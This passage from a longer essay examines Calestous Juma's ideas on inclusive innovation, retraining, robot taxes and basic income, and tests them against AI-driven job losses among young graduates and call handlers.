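In both countries, the change shows up mainly in hiring, which is not quite what Juma described. His retraining claim concerned "old workers" who lose their jobs to machines. Most people who already had jobs have kept them. Graduates who never get hired seem to be losing out instead, and because they were never hired, they do not appear in any count of redundancies.

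Graduates' difficulty also bears on the retraining claim in a way Juma did not foresee, because they have just finished training. In a summary of their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the three Stanford economists distinguish between codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, and tacit knowledge, gained through practice and mentoring. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on codified knowledge and risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge. The economists suggest that AI is good at applying what people have already written down.

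None of these studies tested retraining directly by following displaced workers through a course to see whether they found lasting work. People's chances after a course probably differ a good deal. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2026 study by Manning and Aguirre of which groups and places are most exposed to AI, and which are more likely to adapt if they lose their jobs to it. But if the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge is right, even a very short course might prepare people for the work that AI does best, because classrooms mostly teach codified knowledge. People gain tacit knowledge by doing the job, and employers in the exposed occupations are now hiring fewer beginners.

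## What Juma proposed for workers and governments

Most of Juma's proposals are about how governments and firms should introduce a technology so that fewer people lose by it and fewer resist it. They come mainly from "Oiling the Wheels of Novelty", the closing chapter of *Innovation and Its Enemies*, and Juma applied some of them to phones, taxis and robots in the two 2017 essays. Anasua Mukherjee Das, reviewing the book for the *Journal of Scientometric Research*, quotes the chapter's premise that a society can use technology to solve its problems only if its institutions adapt as well. Juma had no plan for graduates who can't find a first job, or for older workers whose retraining fails.

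### Leaders and their advisers

In the book, Juma wanted "decisive leaders to champion the application of new technologies", according to Adam Thierer's review for the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog. Juma suggested that the rapid rise of robotics and AI might require such leaders "to help balance the benefits and risks of automation", and he thought gene editing and medicine would need them too. He hoped, among other things, that good leadership would limit unrest and resentment towards innovation.

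According to the launch press release, *Why important innovations stall*, these leaders would assess a technology with the knowledge available, act in good time, and then monitor its effects, with advice from scientific academies and advisers inside government. Juma's example of failure was how governments handled Uber. He told Overly that most responded slowly because they expected innovation itself to be slow. In *Exponential Innovation and Human Rights*, a paper that appeared two months after his death, Juma (2018) also called for stronger science advice at the United Nations.

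Advisers of this kind would help governments judge what a machine can do and how soon, but would help much less in deciding who should bear the losses. A scientist could have warned a city council in 2012 that ride-hailing apps were coming, but whether the city owed its taxi drivers anything was a political question that an appeal to "balance" doesn't answer.

Juma was more specific about safety. In a passage that Thierer quotes, he preferred flexible standards to rigid laws because regulators can revise standards as evidence comes in. In another, quoted by Bates, he complained that regulators often fail to compare a new product's risks with those of products already in use. Regulators should make that comparison for AI too. The insurance company's software will give some callers wrong answers, and a regulator should want to know how often the human call handlers do the same. But if the software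 makes fewer mistakes, the handlers' jobs will be in more danger.

### Inclusive innovation

Juma's main proposal for the people who stand to lose was inclusive innovation, which he defined in the Thought Economics interview as engaging the wider society in sharing the risks and benefits of new technologies. He avoided the phrase "equitable innovation" because equality is hard to achieve, and he denied that the idea was a kind of socialism. He defended it on practical grounds, arguing that people are unlikely to support a technology if its promoters leave them out.

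The press release lists five tools:

- public institutions train people in the new field;
- the technology's owners form joint ventures;
- owners manage intellectual property, such as patents, fairly;
- firms divide the market, so that the technology can serve products that do not compete with existing ones;
- governments adopt policies that support long-term technology partnerships.

This list fits genetically modified crops better than it fits AI. Juma told The Conversation that much of the African opposition to the crops came from people feeling excluded, because companies had developed them without local input. A seed company can address that by licensing a patent to a Kenyan research institute or setting up a joint venture with a local firm.

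Call handlers have much less to bargain with. Public training could teach a few of them to supervise the software. Dividing the market could limit the software to calls that nobody answers now, such as those at three in the morning. But the handlers own no patents and no firm that could enter a joint venture. They would have intellectual property to bargain with only if the insurer agreed that they partly own the recorded calls it used to train the software. The technology partnership would be between the insurer and its supplier.

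The practical argument for including people, that it wins their support, is also weaker inside a company. A seed company needs farmers' support because they have to choose to plant a new seed. An insurer can install software without the support of the workers it replaces, so the argument may give it no reason to include them. Juma would need a moral argument here. He came close to one when he called the principle of shared risks and benefits "democratic", but he did not develop it.

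### Mobile phones and Uber in Kenya

In his Quartz essay, Juma compared a technology that Kenyans accepted with one that some of them fought. Some officials at first opposed mobile phones because they feared that the state would lose revenue from its landline monopoly and some of its power to spy on people. Some people also claimed that the phones caused brain cancer. Kenyans still adopted them readily, which Juma credited to an inclusive business model. Handsets were cheap, customers could prepay for calls in small amounts, and vendors had something new to sell. Mobile money services such as M-Pesa, which let people send money by phone, then created work in transaction kiosks across the country.

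When Uber arrived, some taxi drivers physically attacked Uber drivers. Juma thought Uber should look for ways to include the people it threatened, and he suggested three.

Uber could share the market with local taxi services through joint ventures. Juma compared this with café au lait, which he said began as a compromise between coffee and milk traders. Governments and firms could also encourage local rivals that use similar technology, such as Little Cab, which the Kenyan phone company Safaricom had launched. Finally, Uber could remove obstacles for riders and drivers, as it had begun to do by accepting cash and helping drivers in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria buy cars.

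Only the joint venture clearly protects existing taxi drivers, and Juma admitted that companies hoping to take the whole market do not usually favour it. Little Cab gives riders a choice and keeps some profits in Kenya, but taxi drivers who lose fares to it are no better off than if they had lost them to an American app. Help with buying a car is useful to taxi drivers who are willing to join Uber. But Juma expected driverless cars to disrupt the trade further, and the loan could become a burden if they arrive before the driver has paid it off.

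Mobile phones are also an easy case because few Kenyans earned a living from landlines. Juma told Thought Economics that people adopt a technology more easily where it does not compete with existing practices, and he gave mobile phones as the example. The phones might therefore have spread quickly even with a less inclusive business model, although probably not among the poor. AI that answers calls or drafts contracts does compete with existing practices, so it is closer to Uber, for which Juma had suggestions but no success to report.

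### Wider access to the technology

At the end of the Quartz essay, Juma proposed giving more people access to the disruptive technologies through engineering education and open technology platforms. An open platform is one that outsiders can build on, as small businesses in Kenya built on mobile money. The idea is that people who can start businesses with a technology have less reason to fight it. Juma's 2018 paper makes the related point that countries should not depend on a one-way flow of knowledge from the industrialized world.

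*AI and Africa's Future Of Work* (2025), a United Nations University article by the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, cites a study in Nampula province, Mozambique, which found that less than 15% of young people regularly used computers. Those who did had significantly higher literacy and numeracy scores. Marwala concludes that using computers promotes learning, but the scores alone can't establish that, since young people with more schooling are probably more likely to have a computer. Between 2020 and 2024, ten countries, none of them in Africa, received almost 80% of the money for new digital projects in the Global South.

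Juma was right that access is scarce, but it is less clear that access would protect jobs. Marwala expects AI to endanger clerical work, accounting and customer support, the jobs in which educated young people in African cities start their careers. Most workers in low-income countries do informal or manual work, and AI would affect them indirectly, through prices and new services. An engineering course might help a graduate build a product on top of an AI model, but few would-be bookkeepers are likely to do that.

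Brookings' *Technology and the future of jobs in Africa*, which focuses more on robots and online marketplaces than on chatbots, is more hopeful about employment in services. But it argues that businesses will adopt new technology only if they have customers and affordable electricity, transport and finance. It also warns that policies serving mainly the high-tech sector would increase inequality.

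Juma thought Africa needed industry as well as phones and software. Quartz's *Leapfrogging technology is not a replacement for industrialization, says Harvard’s Calestous Juma* describes a paper in which he rejected the popular idea that Africa's mobile revolution would let it skip stages of development. African Arguments quotes the paper: "leapfrogging industrial development is not an option". This makes the proposal about access more realistic. But Juma also expected robots to enter every kind of work, including factory work, and Brookings expects new manufacturing technology to save labour, so industrialization may bring Africa fewer jobs than it brought earlier industrializers.

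### The robot tax and basic income

Juma rejected two of the best-known proposals for helping workers displaced by machines. In the essay that Scientific American reprinted, he noted that Bill Gates had called for a tax on robots that take people's jobs, and that the economist Larry Summers had replied that robots create jobs and that the idea was profoundly flawed. Juma then called a universal basic income, a minimum income that everyone receives, "equally questionable". He argued that both debates focus on the wrong thing, because business models, not single technologies, destroy jobs.

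Even if that is true, it isn't an argument against a basic income. A hotel pianist who lost work in the 1930s still had to pay the rent, whether the cause was records, jukeboxes or the hotel's finances. A basic income may be too expensive or discourage people from working, but Juma raised neither objection.

The business model argument may even support a robot tax. If hotels chose jukeboxes because they were cheaper than musicians, a tax on jukeboxes would have led some hotels to choose musicians instead. Juma had the material for a better objection, which is that a tax authority would struggle to decide what counts as a robot. Uber combines several technologies in one business, and the insurer's software might replace one handler while helping another.

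Juma's views on jobs and retraining also give some support to the policies he dismissed. According to *Here's Why People Resist New Technologies*, Howarth's undated report of a talk at Bentley University, Juma told students that technology typically creates as many jobs as it replaces. But he also thought that machines were starting to learn faster than workers could retrain. Workers who lose their jobs need money until they find new ones, and they need it for longer if retraining works badly.

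The best defence of Juma is that an income replaces only part of what people lose. They perceive losses of identity and power as well as pay, and a monthly payment would not restore a supervisor's authority over a team. But Juma also wrote that concern about livelihoods often triggers opposition, so a policy that secured livelihoods would address a large part of the problem.

Instead of the tax and the basic income, Juma called for "inclusive social policies": faster access to emerging technologies, more support for new businesses, and more open discussion of how poverty and inequality make the effects of technology worse. The first two would mostly help people able to start a business. Discussing poverty might well lead people to propose some kind of income guarantee again. Juma had told The Conversation a year earlier that society needed political reforms to reduce inequity, but he did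 not name any.

### Whether the losers would get a veto

Thierer admired the book and expected it to be the best of the year on innovation policy, but he found the idea of inclusive innovation too abstract. He also worried that putting the idea into practice would let vested interests veto technologies they dislike.

The book's chapter on margarine shows why. American dairy producers persuaded five states to require makers to dye imitation butter pink, and other states required black packaging. A government that invited everyone with a stake in margarine to help introduce it would have had to invite the dairy producers.

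However, the dairy producers got those laws by ordinary lobbying, without any policy of inclusion. People without a lobby, such as farmhands or call handlers, are the least likely to be heard that way, and a formal process could help them. Consulting people also does not require letting them decide. Juma told Overly that companies and governments could reduce resistance by involving the people affected in the design of a technology, which would let call handlers influence how the software works but not forbid it. Juma did not say where that influence should stop, though, and Thierer was right that the proposal needs a limit.

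Bates also worried about vested interests. Unions, industry bodies and consumer groups claim to speak for the public, but Bates expected them to protect their own interests at the public's expense. Bates therefore proposed that an independent body test their claims in a public inquiry, and pointed to Australia's Productivity Commission as a possible model. This is compatible with most of what Juma wanted, since Juma also asked for independent advice and public involvement.

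Thierer also objected that Juma wanted better communication with the public about risks while holding that technology was accelerating exponentially. He doubted that any amount of education could keep up. Flexible standards and permanent advisers would help, because a government would not have to start again with each invention. Consultation is harder to speed up. At the rate METR measured for software tasks in 2026, AI models would be able to handle tasks nearly four times as long by the end of a consultation that ran from January to August. A government could respond by consulting people about rules that apply to any system, such as how much notice a firm must give before it cuts jobs.

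Popoola (2017), in *Of old habits and new ideas* (Physics World, January issue), judged that the suggestions in Juma's closing chapter might not prevent controversies, but that Juma believed they could help people manage them better. Trembath thought the public's scepticism was appropriate and accepted that innovations might arrive more slowly as a result.

### What happened to the horses

Bates also doubted whether inclusive policies could stop innovations that benefit most people from hurting some of them. Bates borrowed the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey's phrase "bourgeois deal" for the bargain in which society accepts that new products will destroy old trades in return for widespread improvements in living standards. Bates thought people would keep to this bargain as long as they expected living standards to go on rising, and that inclusive policies could do little to help.

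In his reply beneath the review, Juma took the question to be whether inclusive innovation is compatible with creative destruction. He answered that it is and gave two examples. The first was mobile phones in Africa, which disrupted an industry and still reached the poor. The second was the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chemical companies such as DuPont stood to lose from the replacements, so they were included in the research to develop them. A later amendment promoted sharing the new technologies with developing countries.

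The treaty is a good example for companies but a less encouraging one for workers. DuPont had chemists and factories, so it could make the new chemicals instead of the old ones. A worker whose only asset is a skill that has just been automated has nothing comparable to switch to.

Juma then conceded that inclusive innovation cannot work in many areas of technological change. He drew this conclusion from a proposal by some Americans to keep a place for horses in farming alongside tractors, which failed because it came too late and tractors were too much better. He made a similar point to Overly about coffee, saying that people will probably adopt an overwhelmingly superior technology "no matter what".

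This matters for AI because Juma had already written that some workers would be replaced, as draft animals were. Together, the two remarks imply that inclusive innovation cannot help the workers who need it most. If software answers every call better and more cheaply than a person can, it will eventually take the whole market, however the market is divided.

But Juma conceded more than he needed to, because he used "inclusive" in two senses in the reply. With horses and tractors, it meant that the old technology survives beside the new one. With mobile phones and the Montreal Protocol, it meant that a wide range of people share in the gains, and he pointed out that in both cases the older technology disappeared. Juma gave Thought Economics the second sense, which doesn't require anybody's job to survive. Farmhands could have shared in the gains from tractors if they had received part of the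 savings, land, or a pension.

For workers whom machines can fully replace, inclusion in this second sense would have to come mostly through income or ownership. A basic income could provide it, and a tax on the machines could pay for it. Juma dismissed both ideas, which left inclusive innovation with no obvious way to help these workers.

### What public education can do

Juma thought it was a mistake for governments and companies to respond to opposition by explaining the technology again, as they often do. According to the press release, many education programmes alienate people by assuming that they object out of ignorance, when the concerns often come from well-informed members of the public.

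Juma wanted public education to improve risk assessment and make it more legitimate, so that people would trust the resulting decisions. Juma argued that people are more likely to accept a technology's risks if they have taken part in deciding on its use. A review from the Cato Institute quotes Juma's complaint that scientists and engineers often communicate in ways that alienate the public. Juma thought learning to communicate better would help reduce distrust.

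The press release also says that the ultimate goal is to "manage risk perception and foster trust", but these aims can conflict. A company can manage what its staff think about a risk without reducing the risk. Juma gave companies better advice at Bentley. Howarth reports that he called it vital to have a system for employees and managers to describe what is going well or badly with a new technology, so that the company can use their answers in later decisions. Whether that builds trust depends on what the company does with the answers. If the insurer has already decided how many handlers to dismiss, asking for their views will probably make them trust it less.
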